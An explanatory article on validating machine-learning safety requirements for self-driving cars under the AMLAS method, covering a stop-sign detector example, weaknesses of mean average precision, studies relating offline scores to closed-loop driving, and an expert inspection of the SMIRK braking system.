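# Validating machine-learning safety requirements against system safety requirements: expert review and simulation of operational scenarios

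## What a machine-learning safety requirement is and what validating it means

Engineers build safety-critical systems, such as vehicles, aircraft and medical devices, to meet written safety requirements. A system safety requirement is something the whole system must do or avoid to keep the risk of harm acceptable. For example, a self-driving car must stop at every stop sign. If the car finds signs with a trained model (a program that has learned its task from labelled examples), that requirement is of little direct use to the people who train and test the model. They can measure how often the model finds a sign in a set of pictures, but not whether a car stops. Engineers therefore translate the requirement on the car into requirements on the model. Requirements validation is the check that any model meeting these requirements would give a car that meets the original one.

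Engineers usually make this check either by asking domain experts to review whether the requirements are sufficient or by simulating a system that obeys them and observing how it behaves. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, includes both. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) revised it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* and worked through one example in detail, a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

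AMLAS has six stages that run alongside development: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The end product is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled data before release. The university distributes it through the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which lists published applications to satellite wildfire detection, emergency braking for pedestrians and sepsis treatment.

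### From a hazard to a requirement on the model

The chain begins with a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. Here the hazard is a car entering a junction at speed because it missed a stop sign. Safety engineers identify such hazards, analyse the risk, decide how much risk is acceptable and write system safety requirements to match. Hawkins and colleagues suggest setting the acceptable level by looking at an existing system's performance, safety standards and the views of people who know the setting well.

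Engineers then assign each component its share of the system safety requirement, called an allocated safety requirement. They state it without reference to machine learning or any other technology. The size of the share depends on the rest of the system. The model's share may be smaller if a second component that does not use machine learning can catch the same error. A human supervisor can also reduce it, but the engineers then have to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

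The last step produces the ML safety requirement, a measurable performance or robustness requirement on the trained model. Performance means a score, such as the share of signs found. Robustness means keeping up that score when the inputs differ somewhat from the training data, for instance in fog. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the step with a pedestrian crossing. The allocated safety requirement is that, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component identifies pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position. The ML safety requirement turns this into a limit on the bounding boxes, the rectangles that the model draws around people in the image. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. After further refinement, the position must be within 5 pixels of the true one, and the accuracy in finding people must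 be at least 0.93.

The translation is necessary because nobody can measure risk directly from a model. It also loses information, since errors that count equally in a score can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is much less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph.

### The stop-sign detector

To derive their allocated safety requirements, Paterson and colleagues start with the number of stop signs that the car could acceptably miss per 1,000 miles, which might come from a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They combine this with the number of stop signs the car is expected to encounter over that distance to get an acceptable probability of missing any single sign.

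The detector processes many images of each sign, however. Video from the camera is a series of still images, called frames, and the detector returns a result for each one. A separate decision component combines these results to decide whether to brake. At 50 km/h and an assumed 30 frames per second, a car covers 80 metres in a little under six seconds, during which the detector processes about 170 frames. The frame rate and the logic of the decision component determine how many of those frames need a correct detection. The 80-metre distance is based on the car's maximum speed and its worst-case braking on a bad road, with enough room to stop comfortably.

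False detections matter too, because a car that stops for a nonexistent sign may be hit from behind or provoke other drivers into overtaking suddenly. Detecting a real sign but placing it in the wrong location can be as bad. If the detector places a sign for an exit road on the main carriageway of a motorway, the car may stop in fast traffic. These considerations lead to three allocated safety requirements, SR1 to SR3, which in turn lead to two ML safety requirements, MLR1 and MLR2.

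| Label | Level | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Allocated safety requirement | Detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres |
| SR2 | Allocated safety requirement | Keep the probability of reporting a non-existent stop sign on the planned route below 1% in each frame |
| SR3 | Allocated safety requirement | Place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
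| MLR1 | ML safety requirement | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs |
| MLR2 | ML safety requirement | Satisfy MLR1 across listed conditions of weather, lighting, obstruction and sign damage |

Paterson and colleagues name the factors behind SR1 to SR3 but give no calculation, so the values are best read as illustrations. The figures also make sense only for a particular car. At 30 frames per second, a false-detection rate of 1% would mean about 18 false stop signs a minute, which is tolerable if the decision component ignores isolated detections but dangerous if it brakes for each one.

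MLR1 uses mean average precision, which combines several measurements. The simplest is recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds. If the test pictures contain 100 stop signs and the detector finds 92, its recall is 0.92. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct. If it reported 96 signs and 92 of those reports were correct, its precision is about 0.96.

To decide whether a report is correct, testers compare the detector's bounding box with the box that a human labeller drew. They divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio, called the intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels square and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 1,200 square pixels and together cover 2,000, so the ratio is 0.6. Testers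 choose a minimum ratio, often 0.5, and count any box below it as a miss.

The detector also attaches a confidence score to each report. If the car accepts less confident reports, recall rises but precision usually falls. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision across all levels of recall. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precisions for each type of object. For stop signs alone, the two are the same because there is only one type.

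One score is thus used for three requirements. Recall relates to SR1, precision to SR2 and overlap to SR3. MLR1 specifies no minimum overlap, although overlap affects the score. Paterson and colleagues accept that the 0.90 threshold needs justification. They propose calculating distances from the development video and showing that an overlap poor enough to break MLR1 would also break SR3. For safety, meeting MLR1 must also ensure that SR3 is met, and it may not.

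MLR2 requires the same score in difficult conditions. Rain and fog each have four levels, from none to high, and the angle of glare has four settings. Ambient light may be normal, bright or dark. The sign may be unobstructed, 10% hidden or 50% hidden, and its damage may be none, minor or severe. Together, these settings make 1,728 combinations. MLR2 doesn't specify whether the model must reach 0.90 in every combination or only as each condition varies by itself, which makes a large difference for a half-hidden sign in fog after dark.

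### The semantic gap

Turning a need into a specification was already hard before machine learning, and Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Mind the Gaps* that autonomous systems make it much harder. They call the result a "semantic gap", the difference between what people implicitly intend a system to do and the explicit specification that engineers build from. They trace the gap to three causes: the environment is too complex and changeable to describe in full, the system itself is complex and hard to predict, and decisions that people used to make now pass to the machine.

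The last cause is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because people fill in missing details without noticing. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London, a goal that a person can pursue while working out the details on the way. Similarly, a driver knows that a stop sign in an advertisement is not an instruction, and that one facing a side road is for the traffic on that road. A human driver doesn't need this written down, but for a detector, someone must either write it down or make sure that the training data contain it.

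Burton and colleagues argue that training a model on examples, without explicit rules, shifts the difficulty to demonstrating that the learned behaviour matches the intent. In their example, a model gives an 83% probability to a pedestrian in one frame. In the next frame, which a person could not tell from the first, it gives 26% to a human being and 67% to a road sign. Hawkins and colleagues also object to leaving the requirements implicit in the data. Accidents are rare, and engineers who want to show that they have controlled the risk of them need concrete requirements to develop and test against.

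Designers can narrow the gap by restricting the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. They can also run other sensing methods in parallel with the model so that the system relies on it less. Burton and colleagues note that the first approach makes the car less useful and the second adds components and cost. Neither closes the gap completely, and Paterson and colleagues describe even the completeness of an operational design domain as a subject of continuing research. A requirement can therefore follow correctly from the document above it and still miss what its writers meant, so checking the wording alone is not enough.

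### Validation, verification and integration testing

Verification checks whether a model or system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements are the right ones. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" (quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*).

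For the stop-sign detector, verification means running the trained model on pictures its developers have not used and checking that it scores at least 0.90. Validation means finding out whether 0.90 is enough to make the car safe. A detector can pass verification by a wide margin and still leave the car unsafe if the metric or threshold is wrong. Testing on more pictures of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

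The method alone does not tell an engineer which of the two checks is under way. Faisandier and Adcock, in *System Validation*, a reference article for systems engineers, point out that both draw on the same techniques, including analysis, inspection, testing and simulation. The purpose differs. To validate a system requirement, in their account, is to make sure that it correctly translates the stakeholder requirement from which it came. ML safety requirements stand in the same relation to allocated ones, one level further down. (Machine-learning developers also use "validation data" for the examples with which they tune a model during training, which has nothing to do with validating requirements.)

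In integration testing, which comes later, engineers put the trained model into the actual system, or a close equivalent, and check how the whole system behaves. This can expose a bad requirement, but it happens late and the cause of a failure may be unclear. If the car runs a stop sign, the cause could be the requirement, the model, the camera, the computer or the braking logic. Faisandier and Adcock warn that a single global check of a complex system makes it impossible to determine the causes of failure, and they list starting validation at the end of a project among the common mistakes. With a trained model, changing a requirement late may mean collecting new data and training again. Faisandier and Adcock also hold that no earlier result is definitive until the complete system operates in its real environment, so integration testing is still needed when requirements have been validated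 early.

The University of York's short guidance page *Validation of safety requirements* notes that stakeholders may disagree about what is sufficiently safe, so it recommends involving a range of them. It gives simulation the modest role of illustrating the behaviour that the requirements specify.

### Where validation sits in AMLAS

The second of the six AMLAS stages covers the requirements on the model. In the 2021 version, its inputs are the allocated safety requirements and a template for the safety argument. Engineers develop the ML safety requirements in Activity 3, validate them and document the results in Activity 4, and use those results to fill in the argument template in Activity 5.

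Hawkins and colleagues list only the ML safety requirements as the input to Activity 4, but they instruct engineers to check those requirements against the intent of the allocated safety requirements, for the specific system and its operating environment. The 2025 version adds the descriptions of the system and its environment to the stage's inputs. A reviewer needs both. For example, nobody can judge whether 95% of frames is enough without knowing how the decision component uses them.

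Activity 4 then names two common approaches. In a review, domain experts read all the documentation to ensure that the ML safety requirements will deliver the intended safe operation of the system. In a simulation, engineers build a system that meets the ML safety requirements and observe the outcomes for a set of operational scenarios. An operational scenario describes a course of events that the system must handle in its operating environment, such as a car approaching a junction in heavy rain. Four years later, Paterson and colleagues give nearly the same descriptions, but they drop the phrase about all documentation and refer to system-level safety requirements instead of safe operation. Neither version specifies how many experts to involve, which scenarios to run, or what result would be good enough.

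AMLAS sets out its safety case argument as a tree of numbered claims. The top claim in this part of the tree is that the trained model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it, and two claims below support it. G2.2 is that the model satisfies the ML safety requirements, and its evidence comes mostly from verification. G2.3 is that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones, and its evidence is the documented validation results from Activity 4. If G2.3 fails, even a perfect verification result no longer supports the top claim. The rationale for the validation approach goes in an accompanying entry, J2.2, so a team that relied on review alone would have to defend that choice there.

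G2.3 covers only the link between the system safety requirements and the machine-learning safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues assume in AMLAS that SR1 to SR3 are the right requirements for the car, and they leave the evidence for this to the safety case of the whole system. Yet they describe both review and simulation in terms of what the whole system does. If a simulated car runs a stop sign, the fault could therefore be in SR1 as easily as in MLR1, and the engineers would have to work out which.

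Verification follows in Stage 5 and integration testing in Stage 6. In the 2021 version, the inputs to Stage 6 included a set of operational scenarios. The 2025 version replaces them with an integration test plan, which contains the tests, the expected outcomes and a justification that the tests are sufficient. The 2021 version also requires engineers who use simulation in Stage 6 to demonstrate sufficient confidence that the simulator represents the actual operating environment. Activity 4 has no such requirement for the earlier simulation, and there seems to be no good reason for the exemption, since G2.3 may depend on that simulation.

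### What "a system which obeys" the requirements contains

The 2021 description of simulation refers to "a system which obeys the specified ML safety requirements", which can be read in two ways. The simulated car may contain a surrogate component, which is a simulated replacement for the detector, with errors that engineers set from the written requirement. Or it may contain a trained detector that has passed its tests. Paterson and colleagues write of "a constructed system in which the ML safety requirements are obeyed", which is ambiguous in the same way.

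The order of the stages favours the surrogate, because Activity 4 takes only requirements and descriptions as inputs and no model exists until Stage 4. But AMLAS is iterative, so a team may return to its requirements after training, when it has a real detector to put into the simulator.

Whether the simulation uses a trained detector or a surrogate affects what it can show. Suppose a trained detector scores 0.96 and the simulated car stops at every sign. This is useful evidence about that detector and its particular errors, but weak evidence that 0.90 is a safe threshold, because the simulation never included a detector that scored 0.90. After retraining, a new model might score 0.91 and pass verification but make more dangerous errors, such as on the signs that appear latest to the driver. With a surrogate, engineers can set the performance at exactly the level the requirement permits and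 so test the requirement itself. However, they must decide how the errors are distributed, because a score of 0.90 does not determine that.

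## How a model can meet its requirement while the system stays unsafe

A requirement such as SR1 limits how many errors a detector may make. The car's safety also depends on where those errors occur and on what the rest of the car does with the detector's output. A detector can therefore stay within its limit while the car still runs stop signs. Validation has to find the faults in the requirements that allow this. Some are in the ML safety requirements, and others are one level up, in SR1 to SR3.

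### Errors that cluster in time

Paterson and colleagues don't specify the logic of the decision component, so suppose it brakes after three detections in a row. Suppose also that the car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), needs 50 metres to stop, and has a detector that processes 10 frames per second. The car covers the last 80 metres before a sign in four seconds, or 40 frames. But the third detection has to come while the sign is still at least 50 metres away, so only the first 15 frames are useful.

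SR1 requires a correct detection in 95% of frames, which could mean 95% of the frames for each sign. The detector may then miss at most 2 of a sign's 40 frames. Preventing three detections in a row within 15 frames would take at least five misses, so the car always stops.

A tester is more likely to pool the frames of all the signs and calculate one rate. Safety then depends on how the misses are distributed across signs. If each frame has an independent 5% chance of a miss, the car fails to brake in time for about 7 signs in a million. If the detector instead misses 5% of signs in every frame and finds the rest in every frame, its detection rate is still 95%, but the car runs 1 stop sign in 20, about 7,000 times as many. SR1 permits even worse patterns.

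Misses are also more likely to be correlated than independent. A faded or half-hidden sign looks much the same from one frame to the next, so a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later.

The same applies to SR2. The detector processes 36,000 frames an hour and, at the 1% limit, reports a nonexistent sign in 360 of them. If these errors are independent, three in a row occur about once every 28 hours of driving. If they always occur in runs of three, the car brakes unnecessarily up to 120 times an hour. Longer runs would mean fewer incidents, but each would last longer.

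### Assumptions about the rest of the car

The figure of 7 signs in a million depends on the brakes and the decision component as much as on the detector. On a wet road, the car might need 60 metres to stop, which leaves 10 usable frames. Or the team responsible for the decision component might raise the number of required detections from three to five to prevent false braking. In every row of the table below, the detector finds the sign in 95% of frames.

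| Stopping distance | Detections in a row needed | How the misses fall | Signs per million for which the car brakes too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 3 | At most 2 of each sign's 40 frames | 0 |
| 50 m | 3 | Independently | 7 |
| 60 m | 3 | Independently | 590 |
| 50 m | 5 | Independently | 4,000 |
| 50 m | 3 | In every frame of 1 sign in 20 | 50,000 |

Moving from three detections to five is an easy mistake to make, because it solves one safety problem and no test of the detector shows its side effect. Other components can matter just as much. The system that Paterson and colleagues describe stores detections in an object database. Because the database has a finite capacity, it has to merge and discard entries, so a car could lose a sign that the detector had found.

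A vehicle's safety depends on its tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, as well as its detector. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that a detector can safely miss an object in one frame if the tracker retains it from earlier frames. But a tracker that misjudges the object's motion can cause a collision even if the detector placed the object safely. They add that different companies often develop the detector and the components after it, which makes these matters hard to agree on. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, had a similar problem in a German project with four prototype vehicles. The project had to define interfaces through which the vehicles' components would report their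 own performance, and it was often unclear what information each group needed from the others.

A threshold copied from another system still depends on that system's assumptions. Suppose a manufacturer reuses SR1 for a car that travels at 25 metres per second and brakes equally hard. This car needs about 78 metres to stop. SR1 covers 80 metres, which leaves less than 2 metres in which to detect the sign. The car travels 2.5 metres between frames, so even a detector that found every sign in every frame would be too late.

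Developers may also be tempted to take thresholds from benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare models. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, describe a benchmark for roadside sensors that counts a detection as correct at an overlap of 0.1 for any type of object. They replaced this with 0.7 for cars, 0.5 for bicycles and 0.3 for pedestrians. A score of 0.90 under the first rule would be a poor guide to performance under the second.

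### Averages, missing conditions and unequal errors

An average can hide a dangerous case even if the errors don't cluster in time. Suppose the test pictures show 1,000 signs, 900 by day and 100 at night. A detector that finds 891 of the day signs and 59 of the night signs has an overall recall of 0.95, but it misses about four in ten signs at night. If the car often drives at night, its real detection rate will be well below 95%, because only a tenth of the signs in the test set were shown at night.

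MLR2 is meant to prevent this by requiring the same score across a list of conditions, but it covers only those conditions. The list omits speed, which Schubert and colleagues cite along with weather and time of day as a factor in how well a vehicle perceives its surroundings. It also omits a dirty lens, so a detector could pass in all 1,728 combinations of conditions without anyone having tested it with mud on the lens.

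A model can also meet its requirement while the system stays unsafe if the requirement counts errors of unequal severity equally. If the detector mistakes a stop sign for a give-way sign, the car will probably slow down and check for traffic. If it misses the sign altogether, the car may enter the junction at full speed. Each error counts as one missed stop sign. Liao and colleagues (2026) give a similar example with a truck ahead of the car. Two predicted boxes overlap the true one equally well, but one is slightly too near and the other slightly too far. The standard measures rate them the same, although only the second makes the car overestimate its distance from the truck.

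### Why a mean average precision of 0.90 is not enough

MLR1 has all of these weaknesses because testers calculate mean average precision from separate images and count every sign equally. It also has other weaknesses specific to it, so a model can meet MLR1 without ensuring that the system meets SR1 to SR3.

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the signs in the test pictures with no false reports, and never finds the other 10%, however low its confidence threshold. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and counts as zero beyond that, so the average precision is 0.90 and the detector meets MLR1. If the test pictures resemble what the car sees within 80 metres of a sign, this detector cannot satisfy SR1 at any threshold, because SR1 requires 95% and the detector finds at most 90%.

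Suppose another detector can find every sign, with a precision of 0.90 at every level of recall. Its average precision is also 0.90. To find all the signs in 100 pictures with one sign each, it makes about 11 false reports, while SR2 allows fewer than one per 100 frames. Even this comparison understates the weakness of MLR1, because a car drives for long stretches without passing a stop sign, and a test set in which every picture contains one provides little evidence about false reports on those stretches.

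For SR3, the same overlap can correspond to very different errors in metres. If a sign is 0.75 metres wide and 80 metres away, a predicted box of the right size but a third of its width too far to one side has an overlap of 0.5. It puts the sign 25 centimetres out of place, well within the 1.2 metres that SR3 allows. A correctly centred box with sides about 71% of the true length also has an overlap of 0.5, but a car that judges distance from the sign's apparent size would then place the sign 113 metres away, an error of 33 metres. Even if such a box had an overlap of 0.81, the error would be almost 9 metres. A car that gets the distance from a map or another sensor might avoid this error, so whether MLR1 is adequate again depends on the rest of the car.

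MLR1 leaves the exact test open. Liao and colleagues (2022) cite surveys that found more than ten ways to calculate mean average precision, which differ in choices such as the minimum overlap and how to interpolate between levels of recall. Whether a detector passes may therefore depend on the method.

Paterson and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They write that a single value can rarely serve as a performance threshold for safety and that engineers must consider several metrics, although their own example uses just one. They say that engineers must justify 0.90 by showing that SR1, SR2 and SR3 are all satisfied, and that the safety case must also justify the list of conditions in MLR2. The only concrete step they describe is comparing overlap with distance for SR3. They describe no comparable step for runs of missed frames or false reports, which in the arithmetic above make the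 difference between 7 missed signs in a million and 1 in 20.

Separate limits would match the allocated requirements more closely. They could cover recall at the confidence threshold the car uses, false reports per hour on roads without signs, position error in metres and the number of consecutive misses.

### Do offline scores predict how a car drives?

The faults described so far show what could go wrong, but not how often a model with a good score drives badly. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, repeat a call by other researchers for work relating models' performance metrics to the safety metrics of whole systems. Several studies have tried to do this by scoring a set of models offline, on data collected in advance, and then letting the same models drive in a closed-loop simulation, in which a model's outputs change what the car does and therefore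 what it meets next. They usually report a correlation between the two sets of results, where 1 or −1 means that one measure predicts the other perfectly and 0 means that it doesn't help at all.

The early studies looked at models that steer directly from camera images. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of these models on driving by an automated expert in CARLA, an urban traffic simulator. Offline, they measured how far each model's steering angle differed from the expert's. They then had each model drive to set destinations among other vehicles and pedestrians, with 25 trips per evaluation. The two measures were only weakly correlated, and two models with identical prediction errors could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Their explanation, which is broadly consistent with the SR1 arithmetic, is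 that errors that vary randomly from frame to frame make the car wobble a little, while a lasting error in one direction ends in a crash. Changing the offline error measure improved the correlation by more than 60% over mean squared error, the standard measure.

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) asked whether large errors found offline always lead to safety violations when the model drives. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, found that they did in their case study, but that closed-loop tests also exposed many safety violations that offline tests had missed. This suggests that a requirement based on offline scores is a good way to reject models but a poor way to accept them.

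The results for detection are more encouraging than those for steering. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car, changing nothing else. The detectors used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to find other road users. With each detector, the car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. Mean average precision had a correlation of 0.81 with the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, and 0.90 with the number of collisions. The paper gives all correlations without their signs. Schreier and colleagues conclude that offline scores are a reasonable proxy for rough comparisons, especially since they take about four minutes to compute, while driving the routes takes three days.

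These high correlations show that the car tends to crash less with better-scoring detectors. They don't validate a threshold, because they could be just as high if the car crashed far too often with all sixteen detectors. Schreier and colleagues also included a half-trained version of each detector to get more variety, and a wide range of quality makes a correlation easier to find. They calculated the offline scores from logs of the same drives, so the scores covered exactly the scenes the car met. A verification team with a fixed set of pictures doesn't have that advantage. The study used only one planner, the component that chooses the car's path, and the researchers warn that another might react differently to the same errors.

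The most recent studies, which test planners and models that turn sensor data into a planned path, have mixed results. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) used the same 36 routes as Schreier and colleagues and found an even weaker relationship between offline and closed-loop results than earlier studies had. One reason they give is that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average over it mostly measures performance in situations where little can go wrong.

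In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for models that had both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Across seven models, the distance between the planned path and a recorded driver's path did not predict the closed-loop driving score. They report a correlation of −0.36, although the seven pairs of values they print give about −0.14. Neither can be distinguished from zero with only seven models. A newer offline score that accounts for collisions, progress and leaving the road predicted the closed-loop score much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. The correlation for its collision component alone was only 0.45.

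That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the eight models all scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, leaving little variation from which to measure a correlation. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving. The model with the best offline scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road came only fifth on the closed-loop score, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. A driving score that combines safety with progress is therefore a doubtful measure for checking a safety requirement. However, a requirement usually has to distinguish between models that are all fairly good, and the collision component was least useful for that.

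*iPad* (2025), a paper about a driving model of that name, reports a sharper disagreement. The model's developers tested 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and found that those with better offline scores for avoiding collisions tended to drive worse in closed loop. They suspect the offline test is the cause, since the surrounding traffic in it follows a recording and doesn't react to the car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, treats offline scores as proxy evidence and recommends combining them with results from a simulation in which other traffic reacts.

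Detector scores probably predict driving better than planner scores because a detector sees roughly the same objects however the car drives, while a planner's mistakes lead the car into situations the recorded driver never met. This is partly reassuring for MLR1 because a stop sign doesn't react to the car, but the usable frames still depend on the car's approach speed and lane.

### Scores that weight errors by their effect on driving

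If ordinary scores treat dangerous and harmless errors alike, one remedy is to weight errors by how dangerous they are. The simplest weight is distance, since missing a car just ahead matters more than missing one far away. Another option is to run the planner twice, once with the detector's output and once with the true positions of all objects, and measure how far the two planned paths differ. This seems the most direct test of whether an error matters.

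Liao and colleagues developed a third approach, a measure called USC. A predicted box gets full marks if it covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object itself. A box can therefore be too large or too near and still get full marks. They average USC with the nuScenes Detection Score, a common measure that combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed.

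The table shows how strongly these scores correlate with collisions in closed-loop simulation, again as absolute values. The two studies used different detectors and set-ups, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Offline score | Schreier and colleagues (2023) | Liao and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.806 |
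| Average precision weighted by closeness | 0.955 | – |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.770 | – |
| nuScenes Detection Score averaged with USC | – | 0.925 |

Weighting errors does help, but the most direct approach performed worst. Schreier and colleagues caution against relying on planner-based measures alone. Weighting by closeness improved predictions of collisions but worsened predictions of the overall driving score, because it gives better scores to cautious cars that complete less of the route. Aich and colleagues weighted errors by uncertainty, counting them more when the model's predictions varied between runs on the same input. This improved the correlation with closed-loop results by over 13% compared with earlier offline measures, and it helped even more in tests with a small remote-controlled car on real paths.

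A weighted score can also change which detector looks best. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares mean average precision with a safety score for four sets of results. The set with the highest precision, 0.37, has a safety score of 0.47, while the highest safety score, 0.58, belongs to a set with a precision of only 0.22. Determining which score is right requires a comparison with driving outcomes. Liao and colleagues listed that comparison as future work for their own measure, USC, in 2022 and had carried it out by the 2026 paper. Because they developed USC, an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

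Liao and colleagues also used a related weighting to retrain SparseDrive, which detects objects and plans a path. The weighting penalised the model for failing to cover the near side of an object. Over ten training runs, the average collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. The nuScenes Detection Score also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a requirement based on that score would have favoured the version that collided more. But Liao and colleagues counted these collisions on recorded drives, where other traffic cannot react, so the same objection applies to this result as to other offline scores.

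No weighting suits every requirement. USC is a measure for obstacles, and placing an obstacle too near is usually safe. But placing a stop sign too near may make the car stop in the wrong spot, so SR3 limits the error in both directions. Liao and colleagues themselves pointed out in 2022 that a detector could get a perfect safety score by placing every object directly in front of the car, but the car would then never move.

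Even a well-chosen score doesn't show what collision rate a given threshold would produce. Liao and colleagues attempted a rough conversion when they estimated how many collisions roadside sensors could help automated cars avoid at an intersection. They started from 5.48 collisions a year, assumed a correlation of −0.8 between the score and collisions, and calculated that a gain of 7.5 points in a safety-weighted score would prevent 2.81 of them. This calculation requires knowing how much collision rates vary between detectors, but they used the random variation in yearly counts, which has nothing to do with the quality of a detector. By the same formula, if the cars alone had reduced collisions to 1.44 a year, the same gain would eliminate them all. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate relies on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop simulation and long-term field studies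 to replace it.

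## How an expert review of the requirements is carried out

Expert reviewers can't tell from a score alone whether its threshold is safe, so they examine the reasoning behind the threshold. They look for defects such as a missing condition, a metric with two possible meanings, or a number that doesn't follow from the requirement above it.

AMLAS calls for such a review without specifying a procedure, but teams can borrow one from software engineering. In the 1970s, Michael Fagan of IBM developed a formal inspection in which reviewers read a document individually, meet to compare their findings, and later check that the authors have corrected the defects. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe a Fagan inspection of the requirements for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. They believe their project was the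 first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors.

SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this is less than 4 seconds, a trained model examines the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. A further check rejects images that don't resemble the training data. If the object passes both, the car brakes. The team deliberately chose easy operating conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the project's code page, RISE's *SMIRK*, forbids any use in a real vehicle. (RISE is the Swedish research institute responsible for it.)

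### Documents and reviewers

Besides the list of ML safety requirements, the reviewers need information about the system and how the requirements were derived. For the stop-sign detector, this includes the hazard analysis, the frame rate, the logic of the decision component, the car's stopping distances, a description of the roads it will use and the calculation behind the 95% detection rate. Without that calculation, they can only judge whether 95% sounds reasonable. SMIRK's reviewers received most of this context in a single specification, which described the system, its operating conditions and the requirements from the whole system down to the model.

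People who know the setting often notice different things from safety engineers and model developers, who are the obvious reviewers. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) derived requirements for a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane. They recommend working through the model's possible failures with domain experts, because the danger of a missed lane marking depends on the road, the traffic and the way the car steers.

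In healthcare, the domain experts are clinicians. Guidance from the University of York gives the example of an autonomous infusion pump for intensive care. Clinicians might ask for a manual override, alerts that inform without overwhelming, and training that maintains their own skills in case the pump fails. None of these concerns model accuracy, so a group of engineers could easily leave them out. The guidance adds that consulting stakeholders is not enough on its own.

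SMIRK's reviewers all worked in automotive research and development. They came from the organisations that ran the project, so the inspection was formal but not independent.

### The steps of the inspection

The people who wrote the specification first prepared the document and invited the reviewers. At a regular project meeting, they explained how the document was organised, introduced a checklist and assigned each reviewer a perspective that matched their expertise. They emailed the same information to those who had missed the meeting.

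Each reviewer then read the document alone and noted questions, problems and suggested improvements. Two weeks after the reading began, everyone met online to go through the whole document and compare notes. The meeting produced an inspection protocol, a list of all the issues. The authors revised the specification accordingly, and the reviewers who had raised the issues checked that the changes resolved them. Individual reading matters because a reviewer who hears someone else's opinion first may stop looking for other problems.

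The team held this inspection once it had a first working version of SMIRK and stable requirements. It inspected the data specification the same way. AMLAS places requirements validation before data collection and training. Waiting gave the reviewers a prototype to learn from, but it also meant that any serious defect would take more work to correct.

Borg and colleagues can trace every change to an entry in the project's version history. Their safety case cites the inspection as the validation result that AMLAS requires. Their description of the inspection omits the number of reviewers and the number of defects. An assessor would want both numbers, along with the issues the team rejected and its reasons for rejecting them.

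### The two requirements that the reviewers added

Before the inspection, SMIRK had two robustness requirements, both from earlier work. One required the model to perform in every situation within its operating conditions, and the other required it to identify pedestrians in any upright pose. The inspection added two more requirements, one for the model to identify pedestrians regardless of their size and one for it to identify them regardless of their appearance.

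The first requirement already covered both, but a tester who reads "every situation" may not think of children unless the requirement also mentions size. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which uses a similar braking system as its example, also lists pedestrian size and clothing among the variations that can make such a system unsafe, which suggests the reviewers chose well.

Neither addition includes a number. SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. Suppose a tester takes accuracy to mean the share of pedestrians found, and 5% of the pedestrians in the test are children. A model that finds 98% of the adults and none of the children would still reach 93%. To prevent this, the requirement would have to set a minimum accuracy for each size group.

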